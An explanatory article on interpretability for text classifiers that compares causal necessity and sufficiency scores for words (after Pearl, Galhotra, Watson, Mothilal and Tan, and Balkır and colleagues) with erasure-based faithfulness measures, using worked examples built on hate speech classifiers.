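# Necessity and Sufficiency Scores for Words in Text Classification, Compared with Erasure-Based Tests of Faithfulness

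## Two meanings of "important word"

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Perspective API, for example, created by Google's incubator Jigsaw, rates how toxic a comment is. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2020) lists The New York Times among the sites that use it to filter comments. When a classifier flags a harmless comment, people naturally ask which words were responsible.

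Necessity and sufficiency scores measure two different ways a word can be important to a classifier's decision. A word's necessity score is the probability that the decision changes when the word changes. Its sufficiency score is the probability that the word produces or preserves the decision while the rest of the text varies. Older erasure-based tests delete words and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. Both approaches alter a text and rerun the classifier, and they share some vocabulary, but they can identify different words as important.

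### What a classifier takes in and puts out

A neural classifier first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "I hate women" gives three tokens, while a rarer word such as "cauliflower" may be split into several. The classifier then turns each token into a list of numbers, combines these lists into a representation of the whole text, and computes a probability for each category. The probabilities add up to 1, and the most probable category is the predicted label. For "I hate women", the output might be 0.94 for "hateful" and 0.06 for "not hateful", so the label is "hateful".

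The probability can change without changing the label. If an edit to the text lowers the probability of "hateful" from 0.94 to 0.60, the label is still "hateful". Some measures of a word's importance use only the label, while others use the probability.

A neural classifier learns its rules from labelled examples. Developers adjust its internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels, and the resulting patterns may differ from the ones a person would use. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, give the example of a classifier for recognising arguments, which tends to learn the vocabulary of particular topics instead of the general structure of an argument.

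### One score per word

The usual way to explain a single prediction is to give each token a score for how much it mattered. The list of scores is called an attribution, and most attributions come from one of two methods.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of a text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The copies closest to the original count most in the fit. A word's score is its weight in the sum.

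*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. If the words of a text are revealed to the classifier one at a time, a word's score is the average change in the output when that word is revealed, taken over every possible order. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output with no words revealed.

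Both methods rest on assumptions, as all attribution methods do, according to Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Each requires a decision about, for instance, what it means for a word to be absent. A more basic difficulty is that a single number does not specify in what sense a word mattered.

### Necessary or sufficient

In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) point out that "this word is important" supports two predictions. One is that changing the word will change the classifier's decision. The other is that the decision will stay the same as long as the word remains.

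Their example is the sentence "I hate women", given to a hate speech classifier. The usual definition of hate speech requires a target group, so "I hate oranges" does not count. For a good classifier, "women" should therefore be fairly necessary, meaning that replacing it with another word should often change the label. It should not be sufficient, because mentioning women is not hateful, and a good classifier should not flag "I live with two women".

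The same two questions separate two kinds of bad classifier, both of which label "I hate women" correctly. One applies the label whenever the word "women" appears, so it flags harmless comments about women. The other applies it whenever "I hate" appears, whether or not "women" follows, so it also flags "I hate oranges."

A single score per word can miss the difference entirely. Take two toy classifiers that output 1 for "hateful" and 0 otherwise. The strict one outputs 1 only if a text contains both "hate" and "women". The trigger-happy one outputs 1 if a text contains either word. Now compute SHAP scores for "I hate women", starting from an empty text:

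- With the strict classifier, the output jumps from 0 to 1 when the second of the two words arrives. Each word comes second in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2.
- With the trigger-happy classifier, the output jumps when the first of the two words arrives. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each again scores 1/2.

In both cases "I" scores 0, and the two attributions are identical. Yet under the strict rule both words are necessary and neither is sufficient, while under the trigger-happy rule both are sufficient and neither is necessary. (The strict case is a version of the two-input example that Sarpong and Commey use to show how scores depend on the starting point.)

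Real classifiers fall between these extremes, so necessity and sufficiency scores are probabilities. Each score is an average over a set of similar texts, called the context distribution, and depends on which set is chosen.

The two scores also rank factors differently in practice. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked eight large language models to make decisions and to name the three factors that had most influenced each one. They then measured the necessity and sufficiency of those factors by changing the input. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical order, ranged across models from 0.18 to 0.35 in a task that matched clients with advisors and from 0.38 to 0.87 in a task that rated the risk of prompts.

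### Intervention and correlation

Texts that mention gay people get high toxicity scores unusually often. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the model-generated texts that Perspective API scored above 0.5, compared with 0.7% of all the generated texts. This correlation may arise because the classifier reacts to the word itself, or because the texts that contain the word also contain insults.

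There is reason to suspect that the word itself raises the score. Reichert and colleagues attribute Perspective's high scores for comments with words such as "woman" and "gay" to its training data, where those words often appear in disrespectful comments. But the counts can't settle whether the word is responsible. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reports a rough check of the flagged texts, in which one author read 50 random continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The counts also depend heavily on where the texts come from. With Perspective still doing the scoring, the share of high-scoring texts with the word "gay" rose from 4.1% to 30.2% when the texts came from a language model whose training data had gone through a toxicity filter.

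An intervention is a more direct test. The experimenter replaces one word in a text with a chosen word, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs the classifier again. The output should change if the original word was a cause of it, but not if the two merely tended to occur together. Balkır and colleagues take this idea from causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, and base both of their scores on it.

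A word that causes a classifier's output may have little to do with the subject of the text. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out test texts correctly, but LIME showed that its predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier used the word as evidence of atheism, although the two are unconnected. An explanation that left out "Posting" because it seems irrelevant would have hidden this fault.

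Intervening on a word in a text is awkward because the word has no obvious alternative value, unlike a yes-or-no box on a form. "Women" could be replaced with "oranges", "men", a blank or a whole new clause, and these replacements may give different scores.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Most readers would find an explanation that included "Posting" odd and one that highlighted "God" sensible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. They worry that a judge could see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model.

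They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. People using it would make better decisions, because the explanations would look sensible only when the predictions were correct, but the explanations would not describe how the model works. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not include human judgements of an explanation's quality. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong about some inputs.

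The common test that needs no human judge is erasure, which removes the words an explanation highlights and checks whether the model's output changes. If those words mattered, it should. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied erasure to neural classifiers of film reviews, scoring each word by how much its removal lowered the model's confidence in the correct label. Some words had negative scores, meaning that the model was more confident in the correct label without them. One was "lacks", in a favourable review which said of a film that "what it lacks in originality it makes up for in intelligence". Many attribution methods also rely on removal. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, as ways of simulating the removal of parts of the input.

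*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) shows how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. It compared ways of scoring words on a set of film reviews in which people had marked the words that justified the label. One method used attention weights, numbers inside the network that control how much it draws on each token. Attention scored 0.417 for agreement with the human markings, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. Removing the top-scoring words lowered the predicted label's probability by an average of 0.129 for attention, 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random scores. LIME was therefore better than attention at finding the words that affected the model's prediction, even though it barely beat chance at matching the human markings. The removal test favors LIME, however, because LIME also gets its scores by deleting words.

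### Two quantities called "sufficiency"

The word "sufficiency" has two incompatible uses in this literature, and they run in opposite directions.

For Balkır and colleagues and Pawar and colleagues, sufficiency is a probability, and a higher value means that the word or factor is more sufficient. For DeYoung and colleagues, it is the drop in the probability the model gives its original label when every token outside the rationale is deleted. A rationale is a subset of the tokens that serves as the explanation of a prediction. If the rationale is enough by itself, the drop is small, so a lower value is better. Suppose a classifier gives "hateful" a probability of 0.94 whenever the word "women" appears, whatever else the text contains. The word is then perfectly sufficient, and it scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

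The drop can be negative. Kamp and colleagues show a film review in which the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone get a higher probability of being positive than the whole sentence does. They find the measure hard to interpret as sufficiency and prefer to call it "contextual impact", because a high value indicates that the rest of the text contributed to the prediction.

Both meanings are in current use. Pawar and colleagues used the higher-is-better meaning in work published in September 2026. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), published two months later, used the lower-is-better meaning.

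"Necessity" causes less confusion. Its counterpart in erasure tests is comprehensiveness, the drop in probability when the rationale is removed, and Balkır and colleagues note that many authors use "comprehensiveness" where others would say "necessity". *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) also treats the two terms as equivalent in ordinary usage, but it then gives "necessity" and "sufficiency" an additional meaning, which concerns whether stated reasons logically support a verdict.

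From here on, "sufficiency score" always means the probability and "erasure sufficiency" always means the drop. "Necessity score" and "comprehensiveness" likewise stay separate.

| Name | Change to the text | What it measures | Value when the words matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity score | The word changes | Probability that the prediction changes | High |
| Sufficiency score | The rest of the text varies | Probability that the word produces or preserves the prediction | High |
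| Comprehensiveness | The rationale disappears | Drop in the predicted class's probability | High |
| Erasure sufficiency | Everything except the rationale disappears | Drop in the predicted class's probability | Low |

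## Necessity and sufficiency as causal probabilities

Courts and health authorities had a use for measures of necessity and sufficiency before researchers applied them to classifiers. If a worker falls ill after exposure to a chemical, a court may need to know how likely it is that the worker would have stayed healthy without the exposure. A health authority may need to know how many healthy, unexposed people would fall ill if exposed. In 1999 Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causal reasoning, formalized both questions.

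### Pearl's three probabilities

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, state the definitions for a cause X and an outcome Y that can each be true or false. For a text classifier, let x mean that a certain word is present and x' that it is absent. Let y mean that the classifier flags the text and y' that it does not. The definitions also use counterfactual statements such as "y if x", which means that the outcome would be y if an intervention set X to x.

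- **Probability of necessity:** PN = P(y' if x' | x, y). In words: given that the word is present and the classifier flags the text, how likely is it that the classifier would not flag the text without the word?
- **Probability of sufficiency:** PS = P(y if x | x', y'). Given that the word is absent and the classifier does not flag the text, how likely is it that adding the word would make the classifier flag it?
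- **Probability of necessity and sufficiency:** PNS = P(y if x, and y' if x'). How likely is it that the classifier would flag the text with the word and would not flag it without the word?

PN and PS are averages over different texts. PN is based on removing the word from flagged texts that contain it, while PS is based on adding the word to unflagged texts that lack it. PS therefore measures the word's power to produce a prediction, not to preserve an existing one. PNS is an unconditional probability, so it covers every text.

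An identity links the three:

PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x', y') × PS

It holds because only two groups of texts contribute to PNS, which is the share of texts that would be flagged with the word and unflagged without it. If such a text contains the word, it is flagged now, so it belongs to the group (x, y), and PN is the share of that group that would lose the flag without the word. If such a text lacks the word, it is unflagged now, so it belongs to the group (x', y'), and PS is the share of that group that would gain the flag with the word. Texts that have the word but no flag, or a flag but no word, don't meet the definition, so they don't count toward PNS.

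### Why data usually give only bounds

Outside computer science, nobody can observe both sides of a counterfactual. Imagine a perfectly run drug trial in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. The drug may do nothing, in which case PNS is 0. Or it may cure half of the population and harm the other half, so that the first half recovers only with the drug and the second half only without it. PNS is then 1/2. The trial results are the same in both cases, because each patient is observed either with the drug or without it, never both.

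For this reason, Tian and Pearl derive bounds. With data from a trial alone, PNS is at least P(y if x) − P(y if x'), or 0 if that difference is negative, and at most the smaller of P(y if x) and P(y' if x'). In the drug trial, PNS is therefore between 0 and 1/2, and the two imagined populations have those two extreme values. PN could be anything from 0 to 1.

Extra assumptions narrow the range. If the cause never prevents the outcome in anyone, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, PNS equals the difference between the two rates. Some bounds are useful even without that assumption. Suppose that 30 in 1,000 exposed workers fall ill, compared with 10 in 1,000 unexposed workers, and that the groups are otherwise alike. The relative risk is 3, so PN is at least 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Courts have often treated a relative risk above 2 as the threshold for legal responsibility because, by the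 same formula, PN must then exceed one half.

Researchers are still working on tighter bounds. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, use incomplete knowledge of what causes what to narrow them. They describe the same obstacle as in the drug trial, which is that the two counterfactual outcomes never occur together.

A classifier removes this obstacle because an experimenter can run it on the same text with and without the word and compare the two labels. An ordinary classifier always returns the same output for the same text, so both outcomes can be observed. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency* that this is a difference between explaining a model and explaining the world. Anyone with access to the classifier can find PN, PS and PNS by counting outcomes, without assuming monotonicity.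 Words often violate that assumption. For example, adding "not" to a film review can turn a positive label negative or a negative label positive.

The remaining difficulty is that the experimenter has to choose the context distribution that defines P in the formulas. Epidemiologists study an existing population, but there is no existing population of variants of "I hate women".

In image classification, this choice can determine whether a set of pixels counts as sufficient. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) shows a small set of pixels that is enough for a classifier to output "ladybug" when a mask covers the rest of the picture. Restoring just 20 more pixels from the same picture changes the label to "adolescent newt (eft)", so the original pixels are no longer sufficient in an almost identical context. The paper therefore distinguishes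 explanations that are sufficient in a single context from those that are sufficient across several.

### Both words, or either one

The strict classifier, which needs both "hate" and "women", and the trigger-happy one, which needs only one of them, make the probabilities easy to calculate. Suppose that half of all texts contain "hate", half contain "women", and the two occur independently. There are then four equally common kinds of text:

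| The text contains | Strict classifier (AND) | Trigger-happy classifier (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | Flags it | Flags it |
| Only "hate" | Does not | Flags it |
| Only "women" | Does not | Flags it |
| Neither word | Does not | Does not |

The strict classifier flags only texts that contain both "hate" and "women". Removing "hate" from a flagged text therefore always removes the flag, so the PN of "hate" is 1. Its PS is calculated from the texts without "hate", none of which the classifier flags. Half of them contain "women", and adding "hate" produces a flag only in that half, so PS is 1/2.

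PN and PS swap values for the classifier that flags any text containing "hate" or "women". Half of the flagged texts that contain "hate" also contain "women", so they stay flagged when "hate" is removed, and PN is 1/2. The unflagged texts contain neither word, so adding "hate" always causes them to be flagged, and PS is 1.

PNS is 1/2 for both classifiers. The label depends on "hate" exactly when "women" is present under the strict rule, and exactly when "women" is absent under the trigger-happy rule, and each happens half the time. The identity gives the same result: 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 for the strict classifier, and 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 for the trigger-happy one. Like SHAP, PNS therefore does not distinguish the two rules.

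Suppose "women" appears in 90% of the texts instead of half, as it might if the experimenter collected variants of a sentence about women. For "hate" under the strict rule, PN is still 1, but PS and PNS both rise to 0.9. Under the trigger-happy rule, PS is still 1, but PN and PNS both fall to 0.1. The classifiers have not changed, so the difference in PNS between them comes only from the choice of texts. If "women" appeared in 10% of the texts, PNS would be 0.1 under the strict rule and 0.9 under the trigger-happy rule.

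A single number can still be useful for separating words that matter from words that don't. Chen and colleagues use PNS this way to score the importance of a feature, meaning any one part of a model's input. They describe a model with three features that outputs 1 only if the first exceeds the second by more than 1, and explain its output for the input (1, 1, 1). Setting any of the features to 0 leaves the output at 0, so ordinary tests that change the input and compare predictions may give both the first and third features a score of 0. But the model ignores the third feature, while changing the first can change the output for similar inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore look for the neighbourhood of similar inputs in which the PNS is highest. The first feature can then score above 0, while the third scores 0 in every neighbourhood.

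The method outperformed existing ones on six benchmarks of image and graph data. But because it takes the highest PNS over neighbourhoods, different features may get their scores from different sets of inputs. The score still can't show whether a feature resembles a word under the strict rule or the trigger-happy rule.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) measures the sufficiency and necessity of a set of features separately, then combines them with an adjustable weight. Users can vary the weight to see how the chosen features change as the emphasis shifts between sufficiency and necessity. Both measures depend on a reference distribution, which the user can choose freely.

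### When words have unequal weights

Real classifiers usually add up evidence from many words. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2021) uses a small model of this kind. The model gives a positive label if 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c is at least 0.5, where each letter is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent. The label is therefore positive when word a appears with word b, word c or both.

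Suppose the eight possible texts are equally common. Three of them are positive, and all three contain word a. Removing a leaves each with a total of at most 0.2, which makes it negative, so the PN of a is 1. Four texts lack a, and adding it makes all of them positive except the empty text, whose total rises only to 0.4. The PS of a is therefore 3/4.

Two positive texts contain b. The one with only a and b becomes negative when b is removed, while the one with all three words stays positive because a and c remain, so PN for b is 1/2. Three negative texts lack b, and only the one that contains a becomes positive when b is added, so PS is 1/3. Word c has the same values as b.

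No word is sufficient in every context, not even word a, which has four times the weight of either of the others. Mothilal and Tan use the model to show why explanations rarely meet strict standards of necessity and sufficiency, and why measuring degrees of each is more practical.

### Three ways of adapting the definitions

In 2021, three groups of researchers applied these ideas to machine learning models in general, though mostly to models that make decisions from tables of data, and their definitions differed.

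Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, stay closest to Pearl. Their system, LEWIS, compares two values of an attribute within a context, which can be the whole population, a group that shares other attributes, such as men, or a single person. The necessity score applies to people who got a positive decision. Irrfan, an approved loan applicant, has a necessity score of 53% for credit history, the probability that the algorithm would have refused the loan if that history had been worse. The sufficiency score applies to people who got a negative decision. Maeve, a rejected applicant, would have had a 28% chance of approval if the purpose of the loan had been furniture.

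LEWIS also has a joint score, and the identity relating the three scores holds exactly when the attribute has only two values. With more values it becomes an inequality, because the joint score also covers people who have neither of the two values being compared. The same complication affects text, where thousands of words could fill a single position.

Galhotra and colleagues also need bounds, even though they are explaining an algorithm. They want to know what would happen if a person's circumstances changed, and one change can lead to others. For example, an older applicant may also have more savings. These effects depend on facts about the world that querying the algorithm can't reveal. The corresponding question for text would be what the author would have written without the word, which can't be answered with the classifier alone. The classifier is enough to test how its output changes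 when someone edits the word out.

Mothilal and Tan start from actual causality, a theory of what caused a particular event, as opposed to what tends to cause events of that kind. They use a version by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and measure an explanation by two degrees:

- **α (alpha), for necessity:** among the contexts in which the feature has its original value and the model gives its original prediction, the share in which the feature is a cause of that prediction.
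- **β (beta), for sufficiency:** the share of all contexts in which the model gives the original prediction once the feature has its original value.

If "cause" means a but-for cause, where changing this feature alone would change the prediction, then α equals PN for a word that is either present or absent. β differs from PS because it includes texts that would get the prediction anyway. In the threshold model, β for word b is 1/2, since two of the four combinations of a and c give a positive label when b is present. PS is 1/3, because it excludes the combination that is positive even without b, and adding b makes one of the remaining three positive.

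β can therefore be high for a word that does nothing. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, describe the problem with brain scans. Since tumours are rare, a classifier outputs "no tumor" for nearly every scan from a typical population, and a single pixel can appear to be an excellent explanation of that output. Their remedy is to change the context distribution, for example by using scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and to demand values of α and β very close to 1. Comments present the same problem. If few comments are hateful, almost any word has a β close to 1 for the label "not hateful". PS avoids this, because it starts only from texts with the other label.

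Chockler and Halpern also object that Mothilal and Tan did not quite use Halpern's definition. In their example, three people can vote for a candidate, who needs only one vote to win. If A and C both vote, neither vote is a but-for cause of the victory, because the other would have been enough. Removing both votes does change the result, so under Halpern's definition the two votes together are the cause. A's vote is part of that cause, which is enough for it to count as an explanation. Mothilal and Tan require the explanation to contain a complete cause, so by their definition only all three votes together explain the victory, which Chockler and Halpern find counterintuitive.

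There is a good case for Halpern's looser clause if the aim is to decide which votes, pixels or words belong in an explanation, but it loses information when used to score a word. The election example has the same structure as the trigger-happy classifier, with three words instead of two. Halpern's clause gives every word in it an α of 1, as it does under the strict rule, because each word is always part of some cause. The but-for version gives a lower value when other words could produce the same label, and a necessity score should detect such substitutes.

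*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) uses simpler probabilities. A "factor" is any property that an input may or may not have, such as containing the word "hate". Its sufficiency is the share of inputs with the factor that get the prediction, and its necessity is the share of inputs with the prediction that have the factor. The paper compares sufficiency to precision and necessity to recall, the standard measures of a search or a test. If someone guessed that a classifier flags exactly the texts containing "hate", precision would be the share of those texts that it flags, and recall would be the share of flagged texts that contain the word. The paper also introduces LENS, a procedure that searches for small sets of features with high sufficiency.

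The table shows the three definitions applied to the examples above, assuming every combination of words is equally common. The last row is for a word that the strict classifier ignores and that appears in half of the texts.

| Word | PN and PS | But-for α and β | Recall and precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hate", strict rule | 1 and 1/2 | 1 and 1/2 | 1 and 1/2 |
| "hate", trigger-happy rule | 1/2 and 1 | 1/2 and 1 | 2/3 and 1 |
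| Word a, threshold model | 1 and 3/4 | 1 and 3/4 | 1 and 3/4 |
| Word b, threshold model | 1/2 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/2 |
| Ignored word, strict rule | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1/4 | 1/2 and 1/4 |

The definitions agree about the words that matter most and differ on the others. Only Pearl's definitions give the ignored word a score of 0 for both necessity and sufficiency. Galhotra and colleagues prove that all three of their scores are 0 for any attribute with no causal path to the decision. Under the other definitions, a reader can't interpret a value such as 1/4 or 1/2 without knowing how common the word and the label are.

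### Converse and inverse

PN and recall differ because there are two ways of saying that one thing is necessary for another. If "hate" is necessary for a flag, we can say that every flagged text contains "hate" or that no text without "hate" gets a flag. These claims are logically equivalent, since each rules out only flagged texts without the word.

Once there are exceptions, the two readings of necessity have to be expressed as proportions, which can differ. The first is the probability of the word given the flag. Watson and colleagues call it the converse of sufficiency because it swaps the word and the flag. The second is the probability of no flag given no word, which they call the inverse because it negates both.

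The two readings can differ widely when one label is rare. For example, a classifier might flag 50 of 1,000 comments, including all 10 that contain the word "vermin". Under the converse reading, the necessity of "vermin" is 10/50, or 0.2, because most flagged comments don't contain it. Under the inverse reading, its necessity is 950/990, or about 0.96, because most comments without the word are not flagged. That number is high mainly because the classifier flags so few comments.

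Measuring PN requires an experiment on the 10 comments that contain "vermin". If removing the word causes 7 of them to no longer be flagged, PN is 0.7. Watson and colleagues class PN with the inverse readings, because it measures whether the absence of the word is sufficient for the opposite label. But the distortion doesn't affect PN in this example, because the calculation excludes the 950 unflagged comments that never contained the word.

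Watson and colleagues prefer the converse reading for two reasons. First, they regard a factor as necessary to the extent that it covers all the routes to an outcome, which is what recall measures. Second, their definitions can express more quantities. When applied to the absence of the factor and the opposite outcome, they also give the share of inputs without the factor that get the opposite outcome and the share of inputs with the opposite outcome that lack the factor. Definitions that only negate both sides can express just two of these four quantities.

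For a single flagged comment, however, PN is closer to what the comment's author would want to know. If most flagged comments do not contain "vermin", that fact helps describe the classifier's general behavior, but not whether the word triggered the flag on this comment. The necessity score of Balkır and colleagues follows Pearl here.

### Whether the measures have to be causal

The groups also disagree about whether necessity and sufficiency need a causal definition. Galhotra and colleagues write that earlier explanation methods can produce "incorrect and misleading explanations", mainly because they focus on correlations between a model's inputs and outputs. Watson and colleagues call this judgement odd and say it conflicts with many common uses of the two concepts. Their framework allows logical, probabilistic and causal readings, depending on how the user builds the context distribution.

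The words "necessary" and "sufficient" do not imply a cause. A square must have four sides, but having four sides does not cause anything to be a square. Correlational scores become misleading when someone reads them as a description of what the classifier responds to. Suppose a classifier reacts only to "Posting", and "Host" always appears in the same texts. In a collection of real posts, "Host" then has the same precision and recall as "Posting", although deleting "Host" would never change a label.

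The disagreement becomes much smaller if the experimenter creates the texts by varying each word independently. "Host" then appears without "Posting" in some texts, and its precision falls to the general rate of the label. In such a collection, the share of texts with a word that are flagged equals the share that would be flagged if someone inserted the word, so precision and β coincide. Watson and colleagues permit such contexts. Their measures therefore depend less on the formula than on whether the texts come from observation or from intervention.

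### Important features that are neither necessary nor sufficient

Mothilal and Tan used their definitions to check the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest. They took 200 test cases from each of three tabular datasets on income and loans (Adult-Income, German-Credit and LendingClub) and ran programs that look for small changes to the input that alter the model's prediction. To measure a feature's necessity, they let the programs change only that feature. To measure its sufficiency, they held the feature fixed and let the programs change all the others.

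The top features often failed both tests. In German-Credit, none of the three highest-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three altered the prediction almost every time. In German-Credit and Adult-Income, the sufficiency of each top feature was close to 0, because the programs could nearly always alter the prediction without changing that feature. LendingClub was a partial exception. Its model relied heavily on a grade that the lending company gives each loan, and changing that grade alone was often enough to alter the prediction. But when the programs had to find several different changes, the grade's sufficiency stayed below 20% with the program designed to find varied answers.

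These numbers are harsher than averages over a context distribution would be, because the programs search for changes that work. A sufficiency near 0 means that changing other features can nearly always alter the prediction, even if ordinary variation in them usually would not. The comparison with the lower-ranked features is also uneven, since the programs could change 17 of German-Credit's 20 features at once. Still, features that LIME and SHAP ranked higher generally had higher necessity. The only exception was the feature that LIME ranked second in Adult-Income.

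## Estimating the two scores for a word in a text

Mothilal and Tan could vary one column of a loan application at a time because each column has a known set of possible values, but a word in a sentence has no such set. Balkır and colleagues present their method as the first to give each word in a text both a necessity score and a sufficiency score. Most of the method's complications come from deciding what to replace a word with.

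### Why a text is harder than a table

Many columns in a table have an obvious alternative value. When Pawar and colleagues tested language models on matching clients with advisors, they flipped yes-or-no features and moved ratings to the opposite end of the scale. Free text has no clear opposite, so they replaced it with the alternative that shared the fewest tokens with the original.

Galhotra and colleagues handle columns with many values by ordering them, for example from low savings to high, and taking the highest score over all pairs. That would not work for words. A word such as "women" has no opposite value, and at least one of the thousands of possible replacements will usually change the label, so almost every word would appear necessary. Even the "I" in "I hate women" would appear necessary, because replacing it with "Nobody should" makes the sentence harmless. A useful score for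 a word therefore has to be an average over many replacements.

Position is also a problem. The third column of a loan table might hold every applicant's savings, but the third word of a text can be anything. If "work closely with" replaces "hate", "women" moves from third place to fifth. The remaining words can also change their grammatical role. If new wording replaces "I" and "women", "hate" may become a noun, as in "The hate was obvious".

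### The two definitions

Balkır and colleagues adopt the definitions of Galhotra and colleagues, which follow Pearl's, and apply them to a position in a text:

- **Necessity:** N = P(f(c[i←a']) = y' | c[i] = a, f(c) = y), with c drawn from Dn(x).
- **Sufficiency:** S = P(f(c[i←a]) = y | c[i] = a', f(c) = y'), with c drawn from Ds(x).

Here x is a whole text, whereas in Pearl's formulas it meant that a word was present.

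| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x | The text to explain | "I hate women" |
| i | A position in the text | The third |
| a | The original word at that position | "women" |
| a' | Any other wording for that position | "surprises" |
| f | The classifier | A hate speech classifier |
| y | The classifier's label for x | "hateful" |
| y' | The other label | "not hateful" |
| Dn(x), Ds(x) | The context distributions for necessity and sufficiency | Texts similar to "I hate women", with their weights |
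| c | One text from a context distribution | "They hate women" |
| c[i] | The wording at position i in c | "women" |
| c[i←a'] | The text c after an intervention that puts a' at position i | "They hate surprises" |

To estimate the necessity of "women", an experimenter would collect similar texts that contain the word and that the classifier labels hateful. The necessity score is the probability that the label changes when other wording replaces "women". To estimate sufficiency, the experimenter would collect similar texts that have other wording in that position and are not labelled hateful, such as "They hate surprises". The sufficiency score is the probability that putting in "women" changes the label to hateful.

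The two scores are Pearl's probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS), except that the texts come from the neighbourhood of a single text. The same word can therefore have different scores in different sentences.

Calculating the scores directly would mean drawing many similar texts, discarding those that fail the conditions, intervening on the rest, and then starting again for the next word. Balkır and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding, so they estimate the scores differently.

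### How the estimator works

The estimator changes several tokens at once, which allows a single altered text to count toward the scores of several words. It has five steps:

1. Choose random subsets of the tokens. To estimate the necessity of "women", every subset must include "women". To estimate its sufficiency, no subset may include it.
2. Blank out the chosen tokens. Neighbouring tokens share one blank.
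3. Have a language model fill each blank with between one and seven tokens.
4. Run the classifier on each new text and record the label. The method ignores the classifier's confidence.
5. Take a weighted average. Necessity is the weighted share of texts whose label changes, and sufficiency is the weighted share whose label stays the same.

Random sampling is needed because the number of subsets grows quickly with text length. A three-token text has 7 non-empty subsets, while a twenty-token text has more than a million.

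Each altered text has a weight of 1/k for necessity and 1/(n − k) for sufficiency, where n is the number of tokens in the text and k is the number that change.

For "I hate women", n is 3. Suppose that the necessity test for "women" produces these invented results:

| Tokens changed | New text | Does the label change? | Weight (1/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "women" | "I hate surprises" | Yes | 1 |
| "I" and "women" | "Some people hate foreigners" | No | 1/2 |
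| "hate" and "women" | "I missed the bus" | Yes | 1/2 |
| All three | "Thanks for the link" | Yes | 1/3 |

The weights of the texts whose label changes add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 11/6. All four weights add up to 14/6. The necessity score is therefore 11/14, or about 0.79.

The sufficiency test keeps "women" and changes the other words:

| Tokens changed | New text | Does the label stay "hateful"? | Weight (1/(n − k)) |
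|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | "They hate women" | Yes | 1/2 |
| "hate" | "I work with women" | No | 1/2 |
| "I" and "hate" | "There were two women" | No | 1 |

Only the first text keeps its label. Its weight is 1/2 and the total weight is 2, so the sufficiency score is 0.25 before subtracting any baseline. The word is fairly necessary but not very sufficient, as it should be for a good hate speech classifier.

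### The weights and the baseline

Both weights divide credit among words. If only "women" changes and the label changes too, no other word can be responsible, so the text counts fully toward the necessity of "women". If all three words change, any of them could be responsible, so each gets a third of the credit. Texts close to the original therefore count most.

For sufficiency, the original words that remain split the credit equally. If "women" is the only original word left and the label is still "hateful", no other original word can explain that label. If two original words remain, each gets half the credit.

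The sufficiency weight is therefore highest for the texts that differ most from the original. However, Balkır and colleagues say that their context distribution for sufficiency favors texts close to the original, though less strongly than the one for necessity. The weights alone have the opposite effect, so this description can be accurate only if the random choice of subsets favors small changes.

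Equal sharing is a reasonable convention, but it does not follow from the definitions. If every text in the example had the same weight, the scores would be 0.75 and 0.33 instead of 0.79 and 0.25.

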